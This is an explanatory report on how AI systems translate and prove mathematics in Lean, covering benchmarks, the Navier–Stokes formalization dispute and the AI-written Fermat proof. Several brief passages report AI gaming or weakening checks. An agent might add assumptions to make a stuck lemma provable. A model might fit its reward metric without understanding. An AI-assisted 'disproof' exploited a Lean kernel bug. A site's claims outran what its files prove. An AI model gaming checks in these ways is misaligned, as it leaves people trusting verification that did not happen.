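AlphaProof is the clearest case of a system that doesn't separate the two tasks. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that its neural network suggests tactics for the search to try and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. The search can then concentrate on the branches that look closest to a proof. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the system has to prove all of them.

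AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib. For its main training, another model translated about a million informal problems into 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. A mistranslated statement was still useful for practice because it was still a definite statement to prove or disprove. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants and trains on those before trying the original again.

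At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, after several days of computation. Its training data almost certainly included informal proofs, but it wrote its proofs in Lean without first writing informal ones.

One of the paper's own examples of a tactic shows how closely the idea and the code can coincide:

```lean
let p := minFac (n! + 1)
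```

This line defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, the key step in a standard proof that there are infinitely many primes. If p were at most n, it would divide n! and therefore 1, which is impossible, so p is larger than n. A model that produces this line has found the argument and begun to formalize it in the same step.

But finding arguments by searching in Lean took a lot of computation. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, AlphaProof solved 56% of PutnamBench using roughly 500 days of processor time per problem, while a DeepSeek model that wrote its proofs in prose earned nearly full marks on the 2024 Putnam competition.

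### How the two tasks affect each other

The full Seed-Prover 1.5 system uses a separate model for each task but revises its plan based on results in Lean. One model writes an informal proof, a second turns it into a Lean sketch with unproved lemmas, and the agent tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can't do either, the system starts again on that lemma with a new informal proof. If it disproves a lemma, the second model revises the sketch.

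This arrangement raised the number of solved problems from the agent's 57 to 80 on FATE-H, from 10 to 33 on FATE-X, and from 359 to 580 of 660 on PutnamBench. The complete system probably also used more computing time, so not all of the gain comes from the informal proofs. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later agents, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Harmonic's system, described in *Aristotle* (2025), combines the approaches by running a search in Lean alongside a process that proposes lemmas informally and then formalizes them. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

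A disproved lemma is useful because it reveals a mistake in the mathematics. The blogger gasstationmanager argues more generally that a failed proof or a counterexample should change how much a model relies on its informal plan. R1 didn't run Lean, but it found the missing elements in its proof about groups of 1,785 elements only when it began to write the count as code. Jiang and colleagues don't see this as evidence against the abilities being separate, because R1 went back to prose to fix the argument. But if writing Lean leads a model to revise its mathematics, the quality of the mathematics depends partly on the attempt to formalize it.

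Working in Lean can also cause errors in the mathematical reasoning. In a problem about prime ideals, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got Mathlib's definition of the height of an ideal wrong. It derived the impossible equation d = d − 1 from this and concluded that the problem might be wrong. The cause was a mistake about the library, though a grader would see a failure of informal reasoning.

Some decisions are part of both finding a proof and formalizing it. Asperti and colleagues list choosing among formal versions of the same argument as one of the difficulties of formalization. The choice can determine which lemmas are available and what remains to be proved. MathAdv contains 30 problems that experts rewrote to look different while requiring the same reasoning. In one, the original describes a triangle as the set of weighted averages of its corners, and the new version describes it as the smallest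 convex set containing them. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems in their original form but not in the new one, and none in the new form alone. R1 solved four only in their original form and none only in the new one. The counts are small, but changing the formulation was apparently enough to stop a model from finding or writing a proof.

Models sometimes choose an argument based on how easily it can be formalized in Lean. Jiang and colleagues describe cases in which a model had a valid informal proof, judged it hard to formalize, and looked for another. Mathematicians do this too. *LeanSide* (2026), a system for students, treats formalization as a process of revising and repairing ideas as the formal proof develops.

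### When can I and E be treated as independent?

The formula F = I·E + (1 − I)·R from the first section holds whether or not finding an argument (I) and encoding it (E) are separate abilities. Whether they are independent matters when we use the formula to predict the effect of improving one ability, or when we multiply values of I and E measured in different experiments.

For such uses, three conditions have to hold:

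- The problems for which the model has an argument are no easier to encode than the rest.
- The model would have the same argument whether or not it had to write Lean.
- Whatever improves one ability leaves the other unchanged.

The first condition usually fails because hard problems tend to be hard in both ways. Here is an invented example with R = 0 (no successes without a correct argument) and equal numbers of easier and harder problems:

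| Problems | I | E | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Harder half | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| All | 60% | 38.75% | 23.25% |

A model with an argument for every problem would prove 50% of the easier half and 5% of the harder half, or 27.5% of the theorems overall, so the 38.75% suggested by the last row is an overestimate. An experiment that supplied an informal proof for every problem would measure E as 27.5%. Multiplying that by the 60% from a separate informal test would underestimate the model's score, giving 16.5% instead of the actual 23.25%. Analyzing easy and hard problems separately, as FATE does with its three levels, reduces both errors.

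The second condition may fail too, since DeepSeek-R1's informal score on FATE-X was 43% when it wrote only prose and 33% when it also had to write Lean. Using 43% for I would count an encoding failure on ten of every hundred problems even though the attempt that Lean checked contained no correct argument.

With an agent, the largest problem is usually R, because Lean's error messages can help the agent replace a wrong argument with a correct one. F/I can then overstate E and even exceed 100%. If an agent starts with a correct argument for 60% of the problems, encodes 70% of those, and eventually proves half of the other 40%, it scores 62%. F/I is then 103%, although E is 70%.

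Grading the argument in an agent's finished proof doesn't separate its ability to find a proof from its ability to formalize one. Every accepted proof of a faithful statement contains a correct argument, even if the agent found that argument only because Lean rejected its first attempt. Graders would have to read the informal argument the agent wrote before first running Lean and record whether the accepted proof still follows it.

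## How often do models translate the theorem itself correctly?

Estimates of how often GPT-5.6 Sol correctly translates a research theorem into Lean range from about 11% to 69%. The low estimate comes from an automatic test that can reject correct translations. The high estimate is the share of Sol's drafts, written with access to the source papers, that experts left without substantive changes. On competition problems, one specialized model passed a similar automatic test 40.5% of the time.

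Most benchmarks in the previous sections supply the formal statement, but anyone who starts from a paper or a textbook has to translate the theorem first. Unlike an encoding error, a mistranslation can pass Lean's checks and lead to a correct proof of a different theorem.

### Wrong statements that compile

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about AI-written Lean code, gives a translation much like this one:

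```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

- `Prop` is the type of statements. The code defines a statement and doesn't prove anything.
- `∀ a b c n : ℕ` makes the statement about all natural numbers.
- `3 ≤ n →` restricts the exponent, and the rest says that the two sides differ.

Lean compiles this without complaint, but the statement is false. In Lean ℕ includes 0, and the translation has dropped the condition that the numbers are positive. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Adding `a > 0 → b > 0 →` repairs it. (c needs no condition, because the left side is then positive.)

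A false statement can't be proved, so a failed attempt to prove it may lead someone to the mistake. Cao and colleagues found their eight faulty miniF2F statements that way. A translation that is true but weaker than the theorem is harder to notice. If the code had the positivity conditions but `n = 3` in place of `3 ≤ n`, it would state a special case that Euler worked on in the 18th century, and Lean would accept a proof of it under the name `FermatLastTheorem`.

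Word problems add the risk of misreading the situation. Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *StepFun-Formalizer*, give the example of a customer who needs at least 550 donuts, sold only by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen. She has to buy 46 dozen, for $344.54. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model trained for translating statements, described the possible costs like this:

```lean
{x | ∃ n : ℕ, x = n * 7.49 ∧ 12 ∣ n ∧ n ≥ 550}
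```

Here n has to be a multiple of 12 and at least 550, so it counts donuts, but the formula multiplies it by $7.49 as if it counted boxes. The smallest possible cost is then 552 × 7.49, or $4,134.48. Lean rejected this attempt, but only because the model hadn't declared x to be a real number. With the declaration added, the statement would compile but be false. The model that Wu and colleagues trained wrote `12 * n ≥ 550` instead, so that n counts boxes. Claude 4 failed on the same problem by calling a library function that doesn't exist.

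### How can anyone tell whether a translation is faithful?

Someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics can usually judge a short statement by reading it. This gets harder as the statement depends on more definitions. A Xena Project post describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every such group. The meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. These include definitions of all the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the list, and Mathlib still lacks most of those groups. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

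In the author's view, the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out one kind of mistake, because if a wrong definition left a group out of the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition that let extra groups into the list would make the theorem weaker, and a proof would not reveal that.

Another method is back-translation, in which a person or a model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original. The reviewers of MA-ProofBench used this method. A model doing the back-translation might see the name `FermatLastTheorem` and write down the famous theorem instead of translating the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object to back-translating proofs because someone then has to check that the second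 translation is faithful. The same objection applies to statements.

Researchers also use models to judge translations. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o assess roughly 10,000 translations by two models, and had experts assess a subset of 100 examples. GPT-4o accepted 42.9% of StepFun-Formalizer's translations and 33.7% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's, while the experts accepted 50.0% and 35.7% of those they assessed. So GPT-4o wasn't too lenient overall, but the experts' sample was small, and GPT-4o and the experts could accept similar shares while disagreeing about many individual statements.

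A judge that seems adequate on competition problems may still fail on harder material. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined some of the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized, and he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry results and found that the project had proved exactly those already in Mathlib. An error rate for all 26 books can't be estimated from these comments, but the AI judges evidently missed many errors.

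The remaining method uses Lean to compare the translation with a reference statement written or approved by experts. Wu and colleagues use a test called BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence). Two formal statements pass if a program can derive each from the other using a restricted set of tactics.

BEq allows only small proof steps that shouldn't change the meaning. Without this restriction, any two true theorems would count as equivalent, because each can be proved without using the other. With unlimited tactics, "2 + 2 = 4" would be an acceptable translation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

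The first section gave the theorem that the sum of two odd integers is even, and a faulty translation with ℕ in place of ℤ. The integer version implies the natural-number version, since every natural number is an integer. Proving the integer version from the natural-number version requires an extra argument about negative numbers, which a restricted search shouldn't find, so BEq should reject the translation.

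The same restriction makes the test reject a faithful translation whenever the program can't find the derivation, for instance because the two statements define the same object differently. Wu and colleagues use the strictest form of the test, in which the only tactic is `exact?`, the library search described in the first section. A mistake in the reference statement also causes a faithful translation to fail. The test can also accept a wrong translation. If the program can prove both statements outright, each seems to follow from the other, unless the test checks that the derivation uses the other statement.

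### From a quarter of competition problems to 40.5%

The first results with large language models date from 2022, when Yuhuai Wu and colleagues, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's Codex a few examples and had it translate competition problems into Isabelle. Codex translated 25.3% of them perfectly.

Wu and colleagues built StepFun-Formalizer (2025) specifically for this task. They trained a general-purpose reasoning model on about 183,000 problems paired with Lean statements and 5,800 examples of the reasoning that leads from problem to statement. They then used reinforcement learning with BEq as the reward. With one attempt per problem, the larger version passed BEq on 40.5% of FormalMATH-Lite, a subset of the FormalMATH problems, and on 26.7% of ProverBench. They report that no earlier model, specialized or general-purpose, did as well.

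The problems, the proof assistant and the test all changed between the 25.3% and 40.5% results, so the rise doesn't measure progress. The strict form of BEq probably makes 40.5% an underestimate of the share of faithful translations. But a model rewarded for passing BEq may learn to phrase statements the way people who write reference statements do, which would raise its score more than it improved its understanding.

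Claude Opus 5, a newer general-purpose model, had similar trouble. In the test by Jana and colleagues, only 23% of its files both compiled and stated the right theorem.

### Is translation harder than proof on research theorems?

*FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills on 175 theorems in theoretical computer science, each from a different paper accepted at one of four leading conferences in 2025 or 2026. In the translation task, a model receives a self-contained statement in ordinary language and must write the Lean statement and every definition it needs. In the proving task, the model receives a Lean statement and definitions written by experts and must write the proof. In both tasks, the models worked as agents, could compile their code, and made eight attempts at each problem.

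| Model | Translating the statement | Proving the experts' statement (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.8% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 7.4% |

The same paper's discussion section gives the best scores as 11.2% and 28.7%. Those figures match 16 and 41 problems out of 143, the size of another version of the benchmark. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

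Wang and colleagues conclude that translating statements is the biggest bottleneck, ahead of proving them. However, the two columns measure success differently. Lean accepts any valid proof, however unusual, but a translation counts only if it passes BEq+, a variant of BEq. This test requires an automatic search to derive the model's statement from the experts' and vice versa.

This test is demanding because the models can choose their own definitions. One of the theorems is that a certain summary of a network can be built in linear time from another kind of summary, a "friendly cut sparsifier". Mathlib is unlikely to have a definition of either, and a translator also has to decide what counts as one step of computation. Two experts could make different choices and both be right, but showing that their statements are equivalent might take a substantial proof, so BEq+ would probably reject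 one of them.

The two columns may also treat the eight attempts differently. The paper doesn't explain how it combines them for translation. A translation score of 11.5% doesn't match a whole number of the 175 problems, since 20 problems would be 11.4% and 21 would be 12.0%. Seven of the eight models' translation scores have this mismatch, whereas six of the eight proving scores do match a whole number. This suggests that the translation score is an average over attempts, while a problem counts as proved if any of the eight attempts succeeds. If so, part of the gap between 11.5% and 28.6% comes from giving the models more chances at proving.

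The way the benchmark was made provides a second estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the formal statements, and the experts had to make substantive corrections to 31% of them and accepted the other 69% more or less as written. The same model passed the translation test 10.6% of the time. Sol had more help with the drafts, because it saw the original paper and a plan of the proof, and reviewers can miss mistakes in a plausible draft. But these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, so BEq+ probably rejects many translations that an expert would accept.

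The drafts support a weaker form of the conclusion. The experts corrected 31% of the formal statements and 15% of the formal proofs, so Sol made mistakes more often in stating the theorem than in proving it.

Some of these mistakes are very small. One of the theorems concerns networks without cycles in which the cost of each edge depends on d parameters. As the parameters change, so does the cheapest route. The theorem says that, for a network with n points, some list of at most n^(C·d·log₂ n) routes always includes a cheapest one, where C is a constant that works for every network. With invented names for the definitions, a translation could read either way:

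```lean
∃ C > 0, ∀ G : Network, HasRouteList G (bound C G)
∀ G : Network, ∃ C > 0, HasRouteList G (bound C G)
```

- The first line says that one constant works for all networks, as the theorem requires.
- The second lets the constant depend on the network. This is trivially true, because one can list every route and then choose C large enough to allow a list of that length.

The second line compiles and looks almost the same as the first, but it has an easy proof. An equivalence test should catch the mistake, since deriving the first line from the second would mean proving the real theorem.

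### What if the paper doesn't settle the meaning?

Authors don't always state whether a constant may depend on another quantity. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system of agents that goes through a paper with its author before translating it. If the context makes the intended reading clear, an agent records it as an explicit assumption, which the author can change. Otherwise, the agent stops and asks the author.

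The developers tried the system on one of their own papers, about the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions. For seven results, the system stated 94 interpretations explicitly. Four more questions could be answered only by the authors, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size. A model translating the paper alone would have had to guess the answers, and a human formalizer would have had to guess or write to the authors.

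Five of the seven results were also wrong as printed. One gave a formula for the treatment's effect when a random disturbance is very large. The proof assumed that treated people are representative of everyone in how they respond to treatment, even among people with the same disturbance, but the paper's assumptions don't guarantee this. In the reviewing agent's counterexample, a coin flip decides who gets treated. When the disturbance is large, the treated half have large responses, but the untreated half would have had responses close to 1 if treated. The formula uses only the treated half and gives 3/2, but the average effect is 3/4.

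A faithful translation of such a result is false, so any version that can be proved must change the statement. The researchers accepted a version with extra assumptions. A benchmark that counts only faithful translations with accepted proofs would record a failure here for any model, however accurately it interpreted the paper. *Paper2Lean* (2026) used agents to formalize 20 papers on mathematical optimization, but it also relied on its developers to correct the 110,910 lines of Lean by hand before release.

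### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even if a model translates the theorem faithfully, the Lean proof may follow a different argument from the written one. This became a public issue after September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a Lean proof along with the written one. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and argue that the Lean version isn't a translation of the written proof.

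One example comes from a lemma showing that two solutions must have the same velocity. Both proofs need an upper bound on the effect of the pressure at distances around R. In the written proof, B measures the size of the difference between the two velocities, A measures how quickly that difference varies in space, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R.

- The written proof has the bound (C/R)·[(B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)·B^(3/4)].
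- The Lean proof has C·[(B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)·B^(3/4)].

The last terms agree, since dividing R^(−3/4) by R gives R^(−7/4). The other terms differ, and A appears only in the Lean version, because the two proofs use different methods. The written proof cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms on the function space L^(3/2). The Lean proof needs only the L² case, which follows easily from Fourier analysis, but using it requires a derivative, which introduces A. An agent may well have chosen this route because it needs less supporting theory.

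Bastounis and colleagues also show GPT-6 Astra agreeing with them. They had told the model they were concerned about a mistranslation and asked it to point out any it found, so its agreement adds little evidence. The example doesn't depend on that agreement, because anyone can compare the two bounds.

Despite the mismatch, the two proofs may both be correct, since valid proofs of the same theorem can use different bounds. If the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof establishes the theorem whether or not it resembles the prose. But readers can't be sure that Lean has checked the written argument. In Min and colleagues' terms, OpenAI's system succeeded at theorem proving, where any valid proof will do, and fell short at proof autoformalization, which has to follow a given argument. Bastounis and colleagues explain that when a system revises its code until Lean accepts it, nothing keeps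 it to the original argument, and it must depart from that argument if it contains an error.

Based on a preliminary look, they also expect to find substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's proof about the related Euler equations. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports a separate argument over whether the theorem relies on a loophole in the official problem. Comparing the two proofs can't settle that argument, because it is about the theorem itself.

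### Is faithful translation impossible in general?

The same paper contains a theorem about ambiguity. Suppose a textbook defines n₀ as the smallest natural number n for which some polynomial equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. A model could translate the passage like this, where `B n` means that the equation has no solution for n:

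```lean
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | B n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

- `sInf` picks the smallest element of a set of natural numbers. If the set is empty, Lean's convention is to return 0.
- `r` is then 1, although the textbook's r doesn't exist.
- `ring` proves the identity in either case, so Lean accepts the code.

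Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example with two unknowns, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. This equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no n qualifies, and the translation is about a number that the textbook failed to define.

They prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether n₀ exists. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. So n₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide this for every program. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there exists" lead to problems at any finite level of the same hierarchy of difficulty. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

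The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on requiring a translator to always produce either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists. Human mathematicians can't meet that standard either. A translator can also leave the question open. For example, Lean's `Nat.find` function returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. A translation could include that existence claim as an explicit assumption and tell the author about it, much as PaperFormalizer does with unclear passages. This adds a condition that the textbook didn't state, so the translation isn't literal, but it doesn't hide the problem. A theorem about the worst case also doesn't show how often models mistranslate the theorems that people actually write.

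### Four tests for AI-written Lean

The Xena Project's post, published a month later, applies a different standard. It sets out four questions for anyone who wants to conclude that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a web page that applies them to its own Lean files, lists all four:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
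3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

None of the four tests checks whether the Lean proof follows the written proof, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code could pass all four and still be a mistranslation in the sense Bastounis and colleagues intend.

Answering the last three questions takes computing power more than mathematical judgment. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. It compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, can check the axioms. It checks a solution against a separate file containing the statement and a list of permitted axioms.

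A proof can be invalid even if two kernels accept it. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a number sequence, exploited a bug in Lean's kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A slightly outdated version of an independent kernel also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean has since added a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

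A person still has to check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem. OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 of the theorems in its October collection, and by the Xena Project's count, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the Xena Project post's author thinks it published some formalizations before they were finished. The 38 therefore aren't a count of mistranslations, and nobody has systematically checked whether the statements match in many of the other cases.

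Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files prove.

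## What limits the strongest systems in research mathematics?

The limit depends on the task. When a written proof already exists, the strongest systems of late 2026 can often formalize it in Lean. The obstacles are supporting theory that Mathlib lacks, the computing power a long proof needs, and a shortage of people to check statements and make the code reusable. On an open conjecture, the main constraint is finding an argument. When a model chooses its own theorem, experts reject most of its choices as not new or not worthwhile.

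Much of this evidence comes from people describing projects they finished, so it shows what is possible better than how often it works.

### A research theorem in two days

In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, describes how he and his collaborators formalized several long papers in two or three weeks. He writes that such work went from possible to easy within six months.

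| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two other regularity theorems for the Navier–Stokes equations | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol's paper on Navier–Stokes solutions with analytic forcing | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
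| Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher's paper on high-contrast homogenization | not stated | 381,000 |

The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem shows that, for a suitable class of solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the points where a solution might break down form a set too small to contain a curve. The project also covered Leray's theorem that a basic kind of solution exists. It produced nearly a fifth as much code as all of Mathlib, which has a little over two million lines.

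The work goes roughly like this:

1. Armstrong collects several papers with different proofs of the theorem. Claude Opus 5.5 acts as the orchestrator, the agent that manages the others.
2. A GPT-6 Astra agent looks for the proof that will be easiest to formalize, and an Opus agent audits its findings. A Claude Sonnet agent then writes an outline of the chosen proof, called a blueprint.
3. The orchestrator manages the construction of a dependency graph, a map of the proof in which each statement is a node and the arrows between nodes are implications.
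4. The agents write the main theorems and the key lemmas in Lean and freeze them, so that no agent can change them later.
5. Up to eight GPT-6 Luna agents and four Sonnet agents write the proofs. Sonnet also audits the code, and the orchestrator can upgrade two of the Lunas to GPT-6.1 Sol for difficult parts.

Freezing the lemma statements prevents an agent that is stuck on a lemma from adding an assumption that would make it easier to prove but useless for the theorem that relies on it. It also lets one agent use a lemma while another is still proving it.

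Luna writes much of the code because it is cheap, and Armstrong estimates that it gets about 80% right. Sonnet and Sol fix the rest. If a cheap model can do that much, encoding a small, precisely stated step is no longer a scarce skill. The expensive models are needed to choose the proof, divide it into steps and repair failures, and the first two tasks are at least partly mathematical.

Armstrong also contributes expertise. He wrote some of these papers and knows which accounts of a theorem to collect. Someone outside the field might not notice if a key lemma was stated wrongly.

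### Do simpler methods work too?

Readers can download the instruction files Armstrong gives his agents. Liehr and colleagues had to build such special workflows themselves in February and March, but now find them largely unnecessary. Their November 2026 guide offers a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from Mathlib.

Requiring the paper to be self-contained excludes a lot, because research papers usually cite other papers for their main tools, and Mathlib may lack those tools. Arnal and colleagues likewise found that success depended more on building missing theory than on the field of mathematics.

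Mitchell Taylor, one of the guide's three authors, writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that his group started when he and a colleague formalized two of their joint papers within a month in early 2026. Since then, more than a dozen people in their research community have verified papers. Taylor calls himself probably the worst student in his Lean course, but says that about ten hours of class were enough for him to check that a model had formalized his papers correctly.

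The group practiced with a game in which a language model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error. Nobody has measured how many errors someone with ten hours of training would miss. The number must also depend on the field, since a statement built from Mathlib's definitions is much easier to check than one that rests on thousands of lines of new definitions.

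### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest Lean proof so far is a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, reports that dozens of Claude agents completed it in eleven days. The final proof uses about 29,500 theorems. The only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, and their only mathematical input was occasional instructions, such as to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

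In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded when Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform built around a dependency graph. Coordination had been the obstacle, since the organization of the work changed between the failures and the success, though the announcement doesn't specify whether the model also changed.

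Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why agents on a large project can't simply fill in `sorry`s in shared files. A change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile the files that depend on it, and agents editing the same files interfere with each other. Prove2Me instead stores each statement separately from its proofs. An agent can prove a theorem from other statements on the platform, even ones nobody has proved yet.

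One of their examples is Huang's theorem about cubes, which settled a question in computer science called the sensitivity conjecture. Here is a shortened and slightly simplified version of the file, with simpler names for the imported theorems:

```lean
import Theorems.Interlacing
import Theorems.SignedCubeEigenvalues
import Theorems.DegreeBound

theorem solution (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) (S : Finset (Fin n → Bool))
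    (hS : 2 ^ (n - 1) < S.card) :
    ∃ v ∈ S, n ≤ Hypercube.degreeIn n S v ^ 2 := by
  -- (combines the three imported theorems)
```

- The `import` lines load three statements from the platform.
- `S` is a set of corners of the n-dimensional cube. Each corner is a list of n true-or-false values.
- `hS` says that S contains more than half of the 2ⁿ corners.
- The conclusion is that some corner v in S has at least √n neighbors in S. The Lean version squares both sides to avoid the square root.

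Huang's proof gives each edge of the cube a plus or minus sign and records the signs in a matrix. By the second imported theorem, half of the matrix's eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n. S contains more than half of the corners, so by the first theorem, the matrix formed by keeping only the rows and columns for S has a largest eigenvalue of at least √n. By the third, some corner in S has at least as many neighbors in S as that eigenvalue, and therefore at least √n. Three agents could prove the three imported theorems at the same time while a fourth combined them.

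The platform checks each proof only against the statements it imports, so Anthropic recompiled everything as a single project after the run and checked it with outside tools.

### Where did the agents go wrong?

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a longer account of the run, includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning, most of them chosen by Claude. The excerpts show what kinds of errors occurred, but they aren't a representative sample.

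Some failures were familiar encoding errors. One file failed with the message "Ambiguous term" because two objects in Mathlib are both called `Gamma`, and the agent fixed the error by using a longer name.

Other errors were mathematical. On the last evening, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved in review. The approved argument had canceled a multiplication by r, assuming that two maps are the same if multiplying their outputs by r gives the same result. This is false for elliptic curves and similar objects, where two different points can become equal when multiplied by r. Similarly, doubling the angles 10° and 190° gives the same direction. The reviewer rechecked its argument and found that it had confused two kinds of cancellation.

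Lean would never have accepted a proof of this lemma as stated, so the lemma couldn't have made the final theorem wrong. But agents could have spent days trying to prove it or building on it. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones. On the same day, a false lemma passed one agent's review and failed a second agent's, which computed a case that the first had only argued for.

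So formalizing a known proof still involved a lot of mathematics. The agents were following a published exposition, but they had to invent intermediate statements that it doesn't contain, and any of these could be false.

They also built a lot of supporting theory, including Hecke algebras, Néron models and the Jacobians of modular curves, partly by adapting files from two human projects. Their estimates of how long the work would take were poor. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took just over two hours, largely because an earlier proof already contained the hard part in another form.

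### What did it cost?

The successful run used about six billion output tokens from an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. A Hacker News commenter estimated the cost at about $300,000, assuming a price of $50 per million tokens. That estimate leaves out input tokens and the failed attempts, and Anthropic's own costs could be quite different from its prices. The finished proof has 13 million lines, so the agents wrote about 460 tokens per line. A line of Lean is rarely more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have been reasoning, reviews and discarded code.

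The number theorist Kevin Buzzard has £1 million over five years for his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's proof, he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. The projects have different aims, however. Buzzard promised his funder only that he would reduce the theorem to results from the 1980s, but he also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

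Smaller projects cost far less. Armstrong recommends one subscription, or ideally two, at $200 each, and he has several. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes).

Computing power is an expense too, on top of subscriptions. Armstrong's agents compile Lean in parallel, and he warns that one or two large projects can overload even a server with many processors. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes almost six hours on 96 cores, so length is a practical limit even when every step is easy.

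### How much do people still have to check?

Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to audit. Its statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers, and Anthropic derived Mathlib's version of the statement from its result. If an agent had defined a Hecke algebra wrongly, the final theorem would still have the right meaning. Most research theorems are about complicated objects like Hecke algebras, so an error in a definition changes what the theorem says.

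Chen and colleagues try to limit human checking without eliminating it. On Prove2Me, a person proposes a "mission" consisting of a main theorem, its definitions and the milestone lemmas, and has to confirm each one. Nobody has to check the lemmas that agents add later, because those matter only if they help prove a statement that a person has checked.

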